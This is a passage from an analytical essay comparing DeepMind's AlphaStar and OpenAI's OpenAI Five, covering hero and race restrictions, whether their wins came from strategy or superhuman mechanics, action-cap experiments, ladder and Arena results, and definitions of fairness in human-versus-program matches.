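OpenAI came close to this test in 2019. Its program won two mirror matches against SG Esports in January, and in February it won a game against Alliance that Berner and colleagues list as "reverse drafted", presumably meaning each team played the heroes picked for the other. By then it could beat professionals without a better lineup, at least within its small pool of heroes.

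The program's drafting estimates also reflected its own strengths and weaknesses. It placed a low value on Earthshaker, a hero it played badly. In the first game against OG, its estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first pick. OG may have misjudged the reduced game, or the rise may only mean that OpenAI Five would have done poorly with the hero OG chose.

### Training with more heroes

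A larger pool would have changed which strategies were available. One commenter in the thread about the OG match wrote that teams usually counter a group attack by split pushing, in which highly mobile heroes destroy undefended buildings elsewhere. The commenter said the 17 heroes did not include the ones that make split pushing work. If so, the pool removed the standard counter to the program's usual strategy of attacking in a group. Irpan was disappointed because strategies learned with 17 heroes might not carry over to the full game, so people could learn less from them.

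After The International, OpenAI tried to add more heroes and spent several weeks training with pools of up to 25. According to nadipity, the first two additions, Drow Ranger and Huskar, came close to the level of the original set. The team then added five others to see whether the program could learn new kinds of abilities. OpenAI says the heroes in these pools reached about the 95th percentile of players and were still improving, but too slowly to reach professional level before the OG match. It had not found out why. The network may have been too small, or the new heroes may have needed more time to catch up.

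A separate experiment gave a more hopeful result. Berner and colleagues compared early training runs with different pools and found that a run with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of one with 17. From this they suggested that an agent trained on the larger pool would reach a similarly high level with about 20% more training. (Strictly, a speed of 0.8 means 25% more.)

The two findings are compatible because they measure different things. To compare the runs fairly, Berner and colleagues tested all of them in games with the same five heroes. The experiment therefore shows that learning many heroes barely slows down the learning of those five, but not how well the program played the other 75. Weak play with newly added heroes was what had held back the pool of 25. The runs also covered only the early part of training, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the slowdown might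 worsen later.

A larger hero pool would also have required a new drafting method. There are 4,900,896 ways to fill two teams from 17 heroes, few enough to evaluate them all in advance, but about 22 quadrillion ways from 117. Irpan thought a learned drafting method could probably solve this, but saw it as one more reason not to expect a larger pool.

OpenAI stopped at 17 heroes. A team member said on Reddit that there were no plans for the program to play with every hero unless training became drastically more efficient. Some players objected that the program had therefore not mastered the full game. One calculated that 17 heroes allow 6,188 different teams of five, or 0.0037% of the teams possible with every hero.

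Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent took up the problem in Honor of Kings, a mobile game of the same type. *Towards Playing Full MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), by Ye, Chen and colleagues, presented a system that could play 40 heroes and beat professional players. OpenAI had begun with random teams from the whole pool, whereas the Tencent researchers first trained separate networks on fixed lineups, then trained a single network to imitate them all, and only then let it practise with random combinations. For the draft, they used a search that examines only the more promising picks. Their system still did not cover every hero in the game, but it shows that this kind of training can handle more than 17.

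### AlphaStar's races and maps

DeepMind announced in January 2019 that AlphaStar had beaten TLO and MaNa "without any game restrictions". This was true in the sense that both players could use every unit, building and technology of their race, and DeepMind had removed nothing comparable to Roshan or wards.

AlphaStar's agents could play only Protoss against Protoss, one of the six pairings that StarCraft II's three races allow, and only on one map. Playing a single race is normal for professionals, but they have to be ready for opponents of all three. DeepMind restricted the races and map without changing the game itself, but the effect was similar to that of OpenAI's limited hero pool. AlphaStar could spend all its training on one pairing and one map, while its opponents had divided their practice among many.

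TLO was also not playing his usual race, so his loss is weak evidence that AlphaStar had reached professional level. The series against MaNa is a much better test, though it was limited to the same race matchup and map.

By autumn 2019 DeepMind had removed most of these limits. AlphaStar played all three races on the European ladder, against opponents of every race, on four maps. Vinyals and colleagues trained a separate main agent for each race, whereas one OpenAI Five network played all 17 heroes.

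The ladder results also show how much the choice of race could matter. Vinyals and colleagues estimated an MMR of 6,275 for the Protoss agent, 6,048 for the Terran agent and 5,835 for the Zerg agent. Under their rating model, a player at the Protoss agent's level would beat one at the Zerg agent's level about 78% of the time. DeepMind had played the December 2018 matches with Protoss, which later turned out to be AlphaStar's strongest race.

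## Did the agents win by strategy or by speed?

Whether an agent won by strategy or by speed depends on whether it would still have won with human mechanics, meaning a person's speed, precision and view of the game, and whether a professional making ordinary decisions would have won with the agent's mechanics. If only the agent would have won, it won by strategy. If only the professional would have won, the agent won by speed, or more exactly by mechanics, since precision and attention matter too. If both would have won, either advantage was enough, and if neither would have, the agent needed the two together.

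Neither company let a professional play with an agent's mechanics. DeepMind came closest to testing an agent with human mechanics in its 2019 games on the European ladder, but it had already answered the question of strategy or speed that January.

### DeepMind's argument in January 2019

In the post that announced AlphaStar's wins, DeepMind concluded that the agent had won through "superior macro and micro-strategic decision-making" and not through its click rate, its reaction times or the raw interface. Its evidence was that AlphaStar had averaged fewer actions per minute (APM) than TLO or MaNa and had taken 350 milliseconds on average to react, which sounds slower than a person. A later agent that had to move a camera had also reached almost the same rating as one that saw the whole map.

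The premises about APM and reactions both rely on averages over whole games, which don't show how fast AlphaStar was in battle. DeepMind conceded on 29 January that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than both players', but it did not change its conclusion.

Only the premise about the camera comes from an experiment. That experiment changed what the agent could see but presumably not its action cap, so it can't show whether click speed mattered. The two ratings also came from an internal leaderboard of programs, and the camera agent lost its only game against a person.

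None of the premises concerns precision, although DeepMind's post mentions that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise" than a professional's. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* highlighted this remark and argued that superhuman unit control undermines the idea that AlphaStar out-thought its opponents.

In the same article, the AI researcher Vanessa Volz said it was unclear whether AlphaStar had out-thought its opponents or merely surprised them by building far more workers and Stalkers than professionals are used to seeing. DeepMind made surprise more likely by drawing its agents from the league without replacement, so MaNa faced a different agent in each game and could not use what he had learned about the last one. Surprise is a legitimate part of strategy, but its advantage fades as opponents adapt, and a five-game series was too short to show how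 quickly.

### MaNa's verdict and the Stalker game

In DeepMind's announcement, both professionals praised AlphaStar's strategy. TLO said it had shown him strategies he hadn't thought of, and MaNa said he was impressed by its advanced moves and by how much its approach varied between games.

MaNa gave a different answer the day after the broadcast, when someone asked him whether AlphaStar had won by decisions or by mechanics. He said there had not been many crucial decisions to make, and he would put the victory down to mechanics. He considered unit control the best part of AlphaStar's play, since it had won every game in which the two sides had similar numbers of units. He thought its worst trait was its reluctance to move on to more advanced units.

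This is strong testimony, because MaNa was in the fights and had no obvious reason to play down the agent's judgment. But his account is also evidence of good macro. AlphaStar's control decided the games, but to reach those fights with as many units as MaNa, one of the world's best Protoss players, it had to run its economy about as well as he did.

The clearest example is the fourth game, in which AlphaStar attacked with groups of Stalkers on three fronts. MaNa had built Immortals, the unit players use to counter Stalkers because it normally beats them easily. Irpan writes that AlphaStar wore the Immortals down and eventually destroyed them all. Its Stalkers could use Blink, a short-distance jump, to get in and out of the battle quickly.

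A simplified fight shows why this helps so much. Suppose ten Stalkers face an army that can destroy one of them every second. If each Stalker stays in place until it dies, the group fires for a total of 10 + 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 55 Stalker-seconds. If the player pulls each one back just before it dies, and it keeps firing from behind the others, all ten survive the ten seconds and fire for a total of 100 Stalker-seconds. In a real fight a retreating Stalker usually stops firing for a while, so the gain is smaller.

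These rescues take only one command a second, which is easy for a professional. The hard part is picking the one dying Stalker out of a tight crowd at the right moment, and doing this on three fronts at once. One viewer was sure that MaNa could have blinked ten groups of Stalkers as quickly as AlphaStar, but could never have picked individual Stalkers out of a large clump so precisely. So a lower action cap alone would not have removed the whole advantage.

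Another viewer compared AlphaStar's advantage to being able to slow the game down fivefold at crucial moments. DeepMind could have similarly tested what a professional could do with better mechanics by running the game at a fraction of its normal speed and slowing AlphaStar's actions and reactions by the same factor. MaNa would then have had more time for every click, while AlphaStar played as before. If he had started winning with his usual strategies, mechanics would have been the main reason for his losses.

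### Choosing targets is also a decision

Irpan was less bothered by the Stalker game than many viewers were. He saw micro as largely a matter of deciding quickly whether to fight or retreat, based on which units are present, where they are and where the rest of the enemy army might be. He was impressed by how well AlphaStar chose when to advance. He also pointed out that earlier bots, despite their speed, had come nowhere near professional level.

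He is right that speed alone could not have produced these wins. But micro can involve many decisions and still require faster play than a person can manage. Pulling back a Stalker that would die in a quarter of a second is an excellent choice, but a player who needs half a second to do it will lose the unit anyway.

The same is true of larger plans. Irpan thought that an army of mostly Stalkers might work only with superhuman control. One viewer added that without such control, AlphaStar would never have ended up facing Immortals with nothing but Stalkers. A player who copied AlphaStar's plan without its mechanics would probably have lost, and so would AlphaStar if DeepMind had slowed it down just before the match. But an agent trained under human limits from the beginning might have learned a different plan and won with it. DeepMind's later experiments used agents of this kind.

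A reasonable test of whether an idea was good strategy is whether people can use it themselves. By that test, AlphaStar's habit of building extra workers is a better candidate than its use of Stalkers. Professionals usually stop building workers before their bases are fully staffed, because each additional worker brings in less. AlphaStar kept going, even when this delayed its first expansion to a new base, so it had workers to spare when the enemy raided them. People can copy this without fast hands, but Irpan thought it was too early to tell whether they should.

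Some of AlphaStar's variety also came from its developers. DeepMind gave agents in the league different goals, and Vinyals explained that one agent earned double the reward for a win if it had built at least one Disruptor, a specialised Protoss unit. Agents therefore did not always work out surprising unit choices for themselves.

### What happened when DeepMind changed the cap

For their 2019 paper, Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under seven action caps, from no actions to no limit. To save computing power, they used a simplified setup with one map, Protoss against Protoss, no exploiters, and 10 billion steps of training. They gave each version an Elo rating based on 11,000 full games. The opponents were early agents from the full league and 17 sets of agents trained to follow particular strategies, such as building flying units early.

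The last column of the table gives each version's chance of beating the version with the chosen cap, according to the usual Elo formula, 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference in rating.

| Cap, relative to the one DeepMind chose | Actions per 5 seconds | Elo rating | Implied chance of beating the chosen version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | Practically none |
| 10% | 2.2 | 1,145 | 9% |
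| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | Unlimited | 1,392 | 30% |

Tests with limits below the chosen cap are the best evidence for DeepMind's view that decisions mattered most. An agent limited to 11 actions per five seconds, or 132 a minute, was practically as strong as one allowed twice as many. The agent became clearly weaker only at a quarter of the cap, perhaps because it could no longer run its economy and control its army at the same time.

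Above the cap, extra speed made the agents worse. A faster agent can do everything a slower one can by leaving its extra actions unused, so the drop must come from what the agents learned in training. Vinyals and colleagues had not expected this result, and suggest that the faster agents may have focused more on refining their micro than on learning diverse strategies.

Reinforcement learning could produce this result because it strengthens whatever wins slightly more games now. Better control of familiar units helps almost at once, while a new strategy usually loses at first. For instance, an agent that is good with ground units will do worse when it starts building aircraft that it can't yet use well. Raising the cap leaves more to gain from micro, so training can keep improving micro for longer before anything else wins more games. The agent practises against current and earlier versions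 of itself, which have developed in the same direction, so it rarely faces other styles of play. It then loses more often to test opponents that play in many different ways.

The gap might also come from how DeepMind measured training. It fixed the amount of training in steps, and an agent takes one step each time it acts. Agents that acted more often would have used more steps per game, and so might have played fewer games in total. In that case, more training might have closed the gap.

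We can't tell from these ratings how AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa, because the ratings come from games between programs. All the programs could select units perfectly, so the ratings don't measure how much that helped against people. The programs also had similar training and probably similar blind spots. Perhaps none of them ever tried the repeated raids MaNa used to beat the camera prototype. An agent also needs far less strategic knowledge on a single map with a single pairing of races than it would on the ladder.

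The December agents also had a looser cap than this experiment's standard one. They could take 50 actions in five seconds, slightly more than the doubled cap allowed, although the two caps counted actions differently and the December agents had stricter limits over longer stretches. If the explanation about micro is correct, their training conditions encouraged micro.

In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO, who advised DeepMind on the later limits, called AlphaStar's style before the limits "a little bit degenerate", saying it often favoured a single kind of unit and ended games with one perfectly executed attack. He saw more diverse strategies very soon after DeepMind restricted its APM. Irpan had predicted after the broadcast that tighter limits would force AlphaStar to learn something new if it was relying too heavily on Stalker micro.

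TLO's account is one team member's impression, and DeepMind also changed the camera, the races and the league training that year. But he attributed the change specifically to the action limits, and the ablation supports this explanation. Together they suggest that the looser limits had led AlphaStar to win with narrower strategies than it could have learned.

### The 2019 ladder games

The ladder was a much better test than the leaderboard or the ablation, because the opponents were people and the agents had trained under tighter limits. Vinyals told Rock Paper Shotgun that there were caps over longer windows as well as the cap of 22 actions per five seconds. Blizzard's matchmaking system picked the opponents and maps, and AlphaStar did not know who it was playing.

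Vinyals and colleagues tested agents from three stages of training. Agents that had only imitated people played 30 games with each race. Agents with 27 days of league training played 60 games with each race. Players identified their accounts, so DeepMind stopped this test while the agents' ratings were still rising. The final agents, with 44 days of training, played another 30 games with each race from several new accounts.

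| Final agent | Games won | Match Making Rating (MMR) |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

All three ratings were at Grandmaster level and above those of 99.8% of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server. So an agent with a camera and tighter speed limits could still beat nearly everyone. But thirty games is a small sample. Under the model Vinyals and colleagues used, each rating has a standard error of roughly 130 to 155 points, so the order of the three races is uncertain.

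In January, DeepMind had rated the agents that beat MaNa at nearly 7,000 MMR on an internal chart. The final Protoss agent was rated 6,275, about 700 points lower. A player rated 7,000 would beat one rated 6,275 about 90% of the time. The gap is too large to be chance, so either the internal ratings overestimated how well the agents would do against people, or the new conditions had made AlphaStar weaker, or both.

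Another comparison suggests that the conditions mattered. TLO's own rating was 6,334, so by the same model the final Protoss agent would have about a 46% chance of beating a player of his strength, and about a 2% chance (0.46⁵) of winning five games in a row. MaNa ranked higher than TLO, but the December agents beat him 5–0 after much less training than the final agent had. Even if the final agent's ladder rating was 155 points too low, its chance of a 5–0 result against a player of TLO's strength would be only about 6%.

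The December agents therefore seem to have been harder for a top professional to beat than the final ladder agent. Faster bursts and a full view of the map would explain this. The surprise of meeting a new agent each game might also explain it, as might DeepMind's ability to devote the whole league to one map and one pairing. The pairing is probably not the reason, since the ladder agent's rating against Protoss opponents (6,196, from 14 games) was no higher than its overall rating.

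The agents that only imitated people provide some evidence that a program's precision does little to lift mediocre play. They could select any group of units exactly, as the final agents could, and Vinyals and colleagues found that the action cap did not affect the imitation agents' strength. Their average rating was still only 3,699, and the players they had mostly learned from were rated at least 3,500. Reinforcement learning then added more than 2,300 points with the same interface.

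Some of that gain was surely better micro, and imitation also introduces mistakes that the original players would not make. An agent that combined a professional's decisions with perfect selection could still have been very strong. But the comparison rules out the simplest version of the speed argument, that the interface alone made AlphaStar a Grandmaster.

AlphaStar's mechanics were also imperfect by then. TLO told Rock Paper Shotgun that it controlled some units worse than people do and sometimes blew up its own units with abilities that damage an area. He also showed a game in which AlphaStar used a single unit to close a gap in a defensive wall of buildings, which takes one well-chosen action and no particular speed. Vinyals credited this mainly to the exploiters, which would have slipped through any hole.

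### OpenAI Five's teamwork and the win over OG

OpenAI said in 2018 that OpenAI Five's strength came more from teamwork and coordination than from reflexes. The program's record supports the point about reflexes. It reacted in about 200 milliseconds when it lost both games at The International in August 2018, and in 217 milliseconds when it beat OG in April 2019. Since reaction time hardly changed, something else must have turned the losses into wins. OpenAI credits eight times as much training computation. It reports that the April version won 99.9% of its games against the August one, though it ran those games on the newer version of Dota 2, which favoured the April version.

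In August, OpenAI Five often reacted quickly without understanding the situation. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* describes a moment in the Benchmark match when the humans used Fissure to block the path of one of the program's heroes, and the hero stood there waiting to die. The program also placed wards in useless spots and let opponents escape by turning invisible.

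An experiment by Berner and colleagues shows that looking further ahead made OpenAI Five stronger. Training multiplies a reward's value by a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. The program's horizon, roughly how far ahead it takes rewards into account, is H = T/(1 − γ), where T is the length of a step, 0.133 seconds. A γ of 0.9993 gives a horizon of about three minutes. Berner and colleagues continued training an agent that had this horizon with longer ones, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes. The longer the horizon, the more often the agent beat its earlier version, although the gains became smaller.

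Reflexes can't account for this, because all the versions reacted equally fast. The program was learning to act to bring about outcomes minutes later, although the result doesn't show that it made long-term plans the way a person does. Like DeepMind's ablation, this experiment compares agents only with other agents.

OG's JerAx described the program's strengths in LiquidDota's *Jerax Interviewed after playing OpenAI*, and reflexes were not among them. JerAx credited its movement around the map, its focus on objectives, its judgment of risk and its skill at bringing heroes together to outnumber opponents. JerAx also thought that human teams give too much of their gold to a few heroes, and that OpenAI Five had shown the value of sharing it more evenly. Any team could adopt this idea without faster reactions. (Berner and colleagues report that the program had itself moved towards concentrating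 resources in its strongest heroes, so it presumably did this less than professionals do.)

However, teamwork depends on communication as well as strategy. JerAx found it very hard to communicate with teammates while OpenAI Five kept up its pressure. The program didn't have this problem because its five networks acted on nearly the same data. Even with the same plan, a human team would still have had to agree on it aloud in the middle of a fight.

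OpenAI Five also judged risk well, but it relied on exact numbers for health and damage at every step. WIN.gg's *OpenAI Five dominate reigning Dota 2 champions OG, threaten humanity* reports that its heroes often survived fights in the first game with very little health. Berner and colleagues noticed that people become cautious when their health is low, while the program seemed to judge very precisely when an attack was still worth the risk. In a Q&A with nadipity and other team members, one player objected that calculating the exact damage of several spells isn't outplaying a human, "it's just out-mathing it".

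OpenAI Five's win over OG doesn't settle whether it won by strategy or by speed. The second game was one-sided, and WIN.gg reports that OpenAI Five began destroying the barracks in OG's base after only 17 minutes. But the match had only two games, and OG was no longer the strongest team in the world. Irpan found it in 11th place in one ranking at the time. OpenAI had not settled the question either. GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches* reports that OpenAI planned to use the Arena games to study how much the program relied on large-scale decisions and how much on snap judgment and opportunism.

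### How teams beat OpenAI Five in the Arena

OpenAI Five won 99.4% of its 7,257 games in the public Arena, or 99.0% excluding games the humans abandoned. The first human win came after 459 games. ONE Esports' *OpenAI's bots trounced humans 7215 to 42 in Dota 2* reports that Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes. It also mentions allegations of cheating on the human side.

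This record shows that the program was far better than the typical team that signed up, but it reveals little about why, because a program with superb reflexes and ordinary strategy might also have beaten most of those teams. The program's losses are more informative. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams won a game. GamesBeat reports that teams with at least one win still lost about three-quarters of their games, but one team won ten in a row, which is too many to put down to luck and accounts for nearly a quarter of all human victories.

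That team avoided group fights and relied on split pushing, ONE Esports reports. Its heroes also killed the program's small soldiers before they could reach the team's base. Buildings in Dota 2 are much harder to damage when no soldiers accompany the attackers, so OpenAI Five could not break through. The team used invisibility to escape and to strike at buildings, and bought items that do extra damage to them. Once the program's ancient was exposed, the team destroyed it quickly because the program did not return to defend it.

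JerAx had recommended much the same after OG's defeat. He said it is a mistake to fight OpenAI Five when it groups up and predicts it will win, and that a team facing human opponents in that position would split up and take the rest of the map. OG had been too confident that it could outplay the program in fights.

OpenAI Five could react to an enemy hero in a fifth of a second, but the winning plan avoided the situations where its fast reactions, exact calculation and perfect coordination helped it most. The program then had to rely on its strategy, which was not good enough against this plan because it could fail to detect that its base was in danger.

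The exploit was not easy, though. The players who beat the program had an average rating of 6,500, well above the roughly 5,000 that OpenAI puts at the 95th percentile. Greg Brockman told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of simple trick that defeats hand-written bots, even with a whole community cataloguing the program's weaknesses. ONE Esports also quotes him acknowledging that the scripted parts were a clear weakness that training would not fix, whereas the program could still learn to deal with invisibility.

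WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* explains that OpenAI had switched off OpenAI Five's learning during the event, so every team faced the same version and could repeat whatever had worked. AlphaStar never faced this kind of test in public. Its ladder opponents did not know whom they were playing, and Vinyals and colleagues say their results do not directly measure how well it would hold up against people who played it repeatedly and looked for weaknesses.

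## What makes a match between a person and a program fair

People who argued about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five often meant different things by a fair match. Some wanted the same rules for both sides, others wanted the program to see and act within roughly human limits, and others only wanted to know which side made the better decisions. Canaan and colleagues start from a view common in sport, that a contest is unfair if circumstances that should not affect the game substantially favour one side. It would be unfair to give chess players pieces according to how much weight they could lift, but strength is supposed to matter in weightlifting. By this definition, AlphaStar's bursts of clicks were unfair only if StarCraft II isn't supposed to reward fast clicking.

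Canaan and colleagues note that contests between people regulate some physical differences, for instance through weight classes and bans on certain drugs, but treat most other advantages as skill. Fans may praise a player for calculating further ahead or handling stress better, but call the same advantage unfair in a machine.

### Same rules for both sides

The simplest proposal, holding the program to the rules that people already follow, would exclude programs altogether if taken literally. Tournaments have disqualified players for using mice that carry out several actions at once, and a program automates everything it does. Lifting the ban on automation for both sides would treat them equally too, but it would also allow the zergling script, with its 8,000 actions a minute.

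The same limit on actions can also restrict one side far more than the other. A single AlphaStar action can combine a choice of units, a command and a target, and DeepMind noted in its October 2019 announcement that such an action counts as up to three on the game's own counter. If both sides had to keep to AlphaStar's later cap of 22 actions in five seconds, a person who needed three inputs for every order could give only seven orders in that time, while AlphaStar could give 22.

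The ladder's rule on maps applied equally to AlphaStar and to people. Blizzard changed the set of seven maps a few weeks before DeepMind's test, and DeepMind did not retrain the agent, so AlphaStar played only on the four maps that had stayed in use. Vinyals and colleagues point out that people on the ladder also have to accept only four maps. The effect still differed a little, because a person who avoids three maps is usually still able to play them.

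Peter Stone and colleagues had a looser aim when they wrote rules for a football match between robots and people. As Canaan and colleagues describe it, the rules should preserve "the essence of the game", so that if the robots won, most people would agree they had won at football. A robot should not run much faster than a person can, and should communicate with its teammates only through sounds a person could hear. OpenAI Five would have met the rule on communication, since its five networks sent each other no messages and did not need to. Organisers would still have to decide whether having to talk to teammates is part of the essence of Dota 2.

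### Same inputs and outputs

A stricter proposal is to give the program the same screen, mouse and keyboard as its opponent. This requirement can be excessive in board games. When DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, a person entered the position into the program and placed its stones. Canaan and colleagues argue that a camera and a robotic arm would not have made AlphaGo a better Go player or the match fairer. The case for equal equipment is stronger in StarCraft II, where looking and clicking take time that a player needs for other things.

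But equal equipment doesn't guarantee equal limits. A robotic hand using an ordinary mouse could still click far faster and more accurately than a person. A camera can capture a whole monitor sharply, whereas the human eye has a blind spot and sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze. Most complaints about AlphaStar concerned its speed, precision and view of the map, all of which a developer can limit without building a robot.

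### No ability beyond a human's

TLO used this standard in October 2019, when he wrote that AlphaStar's control was not on a level "that a human couldn't theoretically achieve". The standard suits a single ability but works less well for several at once. A program could react as fast as the quickest professional, aim as well as the most accurate one and divide its attention as well as the best multitasker. Each ability would be within human reach, but no human has all three, let alone in every minute of every game.

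The standard also can't cover every ability. If a program were never allowed to judge a battle better than a person, it could at most match the best players. Whoever sets the limits therefore has to choose which abilities to hold at a human level and which to leave unrestricted.

Developers usually don't handicap a program to match the effect of nerves on a human player. Garry Kasparov, the chess champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997, mentioned fear and the need for rest as differences between the two sides. Ke Jie, who lost to AlphaGo, said psychological factors may be "the weakest part of human beings". A developer could make a program's judgment less reliable under stress, but Canaan and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player.

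### Indistinguishable from a person

Anonymous games on the European ladder gave this idea a partial test. Most players there agreed to take part, and people often use anonymous account names, so a nameless opponent did not look suspicious. Korzekwa expected the secrecy to push DeepMind towards realistic limits, because players would probably have recognised an agent with the January version's speed and accuracy, which would have spoiled the experiment.

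Players identified AlphaStar, though apparently mostly after the game. Lowko, who played in the league for the top 2% of players, noticed odd behaviour only near the end of his game. His opponent lifted its buildings off the ground when it had clearly lost, and dropped workers into his base to attack his units. The replay then showed that it had never used a control group, and replays from other players showed the same. Korzekwa thought it was unclear whether anyone had recognised the agent during a match.

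This is unsurprising, because players see their opponent's units during a game but not the clicks that control them, so they may not notice when an agent selects units in a way no person could. The replays were a more thorough test, and the missing control groups did point to a real difference in the interface. But they didn't show how much AlphaStar gained from that difference, and AlphaStar still lost to Lowko.

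AlphaStar lost its anonymity 50 games into the test of agents trained for 27 days, and DeepMind ended that test early. For the final test, DeepMind spread the games over several accounts and gave each account a random starting rating drawn from its estimates for the earlier agents. Because this made Blizzard's running ratings unreliable, DeepMind calculated AlphaStar's ratings from the game results, using Blizzard's probability model. To check the method, Vinyals and colleagues applied it to TLO's last 200 matches and came within two points of the average rating that Blizzard's system reported.

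Looking human is a poor definition of fairness, however, because it penalizes a program for original play. In 2016, AlphaGo made a move against Lee Sedol that, by its own estimate, a person would have played about once in ten million times. Anyone trying to spot the machine would have picked out that move, but also one of Lee's, to which AlphaGo gave a similar probability. A program could also look human while keeping an unfair advantage. For example, AlphaStar could have appeared to use control groups while still selecting exactly the units it wanted.

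Secrecy can also put the human side at a disadvantage. Kasparov complained that IBM should have let him see Deep Blue's earlier games before the match. AlphaStar had learned from recorded human games, but its opponents on the ladder could not use what they knew about it because they didn't know they were facing it. Vinyals and colleagues chose these conditions to get a stable estimate of the agent's strength.

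### Limits as a way to measure skill

Korzekwa argues for limits mainly because they make a win more informative, rather than out of fairness to the opponent. Everyone already knows that computers can act faster than people and keep track of more at once, he argues, so a win that rests on these advantages teaches us little. He is more interested in whether a program can make better decisions. On this view, an action cap works like an experimental control, keeping speed from affecting the result so that researchers can study the program's decisions.

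A control of this kind doesn't have to match human ability. A win at half a professional's speed is better evidence of good decisions than a win at equal speed, and Korzekwa reports that some StarCraft players said nothing less would impress them. A loss at half speed is much weaker evidence of bad decisions, since the cap might have caused it. When the agent has an advantage, a loss is more informative than a win. OpenAI Five lost twice at The International although it reacted quickly and received data on everything its team could see, which is good evidence that its decisions were worse than its opponents'.

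The right limits therefore depend on what the match is meant to test. Canaan and colleagues cite Haomiao Huang, who defended AlphaStar's superhuman unit control by arguing that DeepMind wanted methods for complex real-world problems. For that purpose, a strategy that makes full use of the agent's strengths is a good result, and a cap would hide it. But DeepMind had claimed in January that AlphaStar won through better decisions, and testing that claim requires tight limits on the agent's other advantages.

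This seems the most useful of the five ideas because it gives a reason for choosing one limit over another. It is difficult to apply when skills are hard to separate. A player who picks the right target in a quarter of a second is both deciding well and acting fast, and no cap can remove the speed without also affecting the decision.

Limits also can't guarantee that the game tests what researchers hope it tests. Korzekwa concludes that either AI can plan ahead, balance priorities and develop effective tactics, or StarCraft II requires less of these abilities than it seems to. Canaan and colleagues cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people infer competence from performance. For example, we expect the world's best Go player to manage on a board of a different size, but most programs can't do this without new training.

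### Seven dimensions of fairness

Canaan and colleagues divide fairness into seven dimensions, each a matter of degree, and say the list is not exhaustive. The table applies these dimensions to the version of AlphaStar that played on the ladder and the version of OpenAI Five that beat OG.

| Dimension | What it compares | AlphaStar | OpenAI Five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What each side perceives | Unit list, with some details hidden off camera | Data on everything its team could see |
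| Output | Available actions, speed and precision | 22 actions per 5 seconds, no mouse | One action per hero every four frames, no mouse |
| Experience | Practice at this game and similar ones | 44 days of training, with 16,000 games at once per learning agent | About 45,000 years of play |
| Knowledge | Facts and advice compiled by others | 971,000 human replays | Scripts and rewards written by people who knew the game |
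| Compute | Computing power | 384 specialised chips in training, one consumer graphics card in play | Eight times the training computation of the August 2018 version |
| Psychological | Fear, joy, fatigue | None | None |
| Common sense | Knowledge of the world outside the game | None | None |

(The 384 chips are Google's tensor processing units. DeepMind trained 12 agents in parallel and used 32 units for each.)

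Common sense is the only dimension on which people clearly had the advantage, though it matters less in these games than in one where players must read signs or follow spoken instructions. Between January and October 2019, DeepMind made AlphaStar's conditions more like a human player's, mainly on input and output, which are also the dimensions that sports regulate between people.

Some of the others are hard even to measure. One could compare computing power by the energy each side uses, but no one knows how much of a player's energy goes into the game rather than into staying alive. Counting the positions each side examines would heavily favour computers. Comparing how much money each side costs would raise a different question, whether the program is a cheaper way to do the job.

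Attempts to equalise knowledge and calculation can also become absurd. If a chess program may use a table of openings and try out moves in memory, perhaps its opponent should have the same table and a spare board. Canaan and colleagues extend this reasoning until the person also has a copy of the program, and one algorithm picks the moves for both sides. Taking tools away from the program does not solve the problem either, because everything it does is calculation, and critics could dismiss any win on that ground.

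They conclude that a match could be completely fair only if the program were essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human with a lifetime of experience. This follows if complete fairness means equality on all seven dimensions. But their definition, taken from sport, requires only that factors which shouldn't affect the game don't decide the outcome, and no one expects two human players to have practised equally or to be equally calm. A match between a person and a program could be fair in this weaker sense.

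Their conclusion is more convincing about intelligence, the paper's main subject. They argue that no win at a single game can show that a program has human-level intelligence, because the two sides differ in too many ways. They still see some value in such wins. They observe that after a program reaches a milestone, researchers usually reduce its dependence on special advantages, as DeepMind did in 2019.

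### What developers should report

Developers can publish enough information for readers to apply their own definitions of fairness, even if no single definition satisfies everyone. *Towards Game-Playing AI Benchmarks via Performance Reporting Standards* (Volz and Naujoks, 2020) proposes that researchers report the problem and the abilities it requires, the program and its complexity, and how they measured and combined the results. The proposal was mainly intended to help researchers and game studios compare algorithms, but the same information is useful for judging a match against people.

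Volz and Naujoks distinguish benchmarks, which are sets of varied tests, from milestones, which are single, narrowly defined challenges. The matches against MaNa and OG were milestones. They consider such wins impressive but hard to learn from, because the winning system usually combines many parts, costs too much to test thoroughly and has no rival to compare it with.

DeepMind and OpenAI both described the problem well. They published what their agents observed and which actions they could take, though DeepMind never defined the "duplicate" actions that didn't count toward its cap. DeepMind also reported the number of games behind each rating and the formula it used. OpenAI's most famous result rests on two games, and its Arena record includes thousands, but against teams of very mixed strength.

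Volz and Naujoks also want results that others can reproduce at a reasonable cost and that still hold after small changes to the game. OpenAI repeated its training once, with Rerun. DeepMind released its ladder replays and an outline of its code, but few outsiders could afford to repeat 44 days of training on hundreds of specialised chips. OpenAI responded to one small change, an update to the hero Lich's abilities, by dropping him from the pool.

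Volz and Naujoks suggest isolating an ability by testing programs on tasks that require different amounts of it. DeepMind's experiment with seven action caps comes close to this for speed. Neither DeepMind nor OpenAI published similar tests for reaction time or precision, the two advantages that are hardest to judge from the matches.

### How DeepMind had its limits approved

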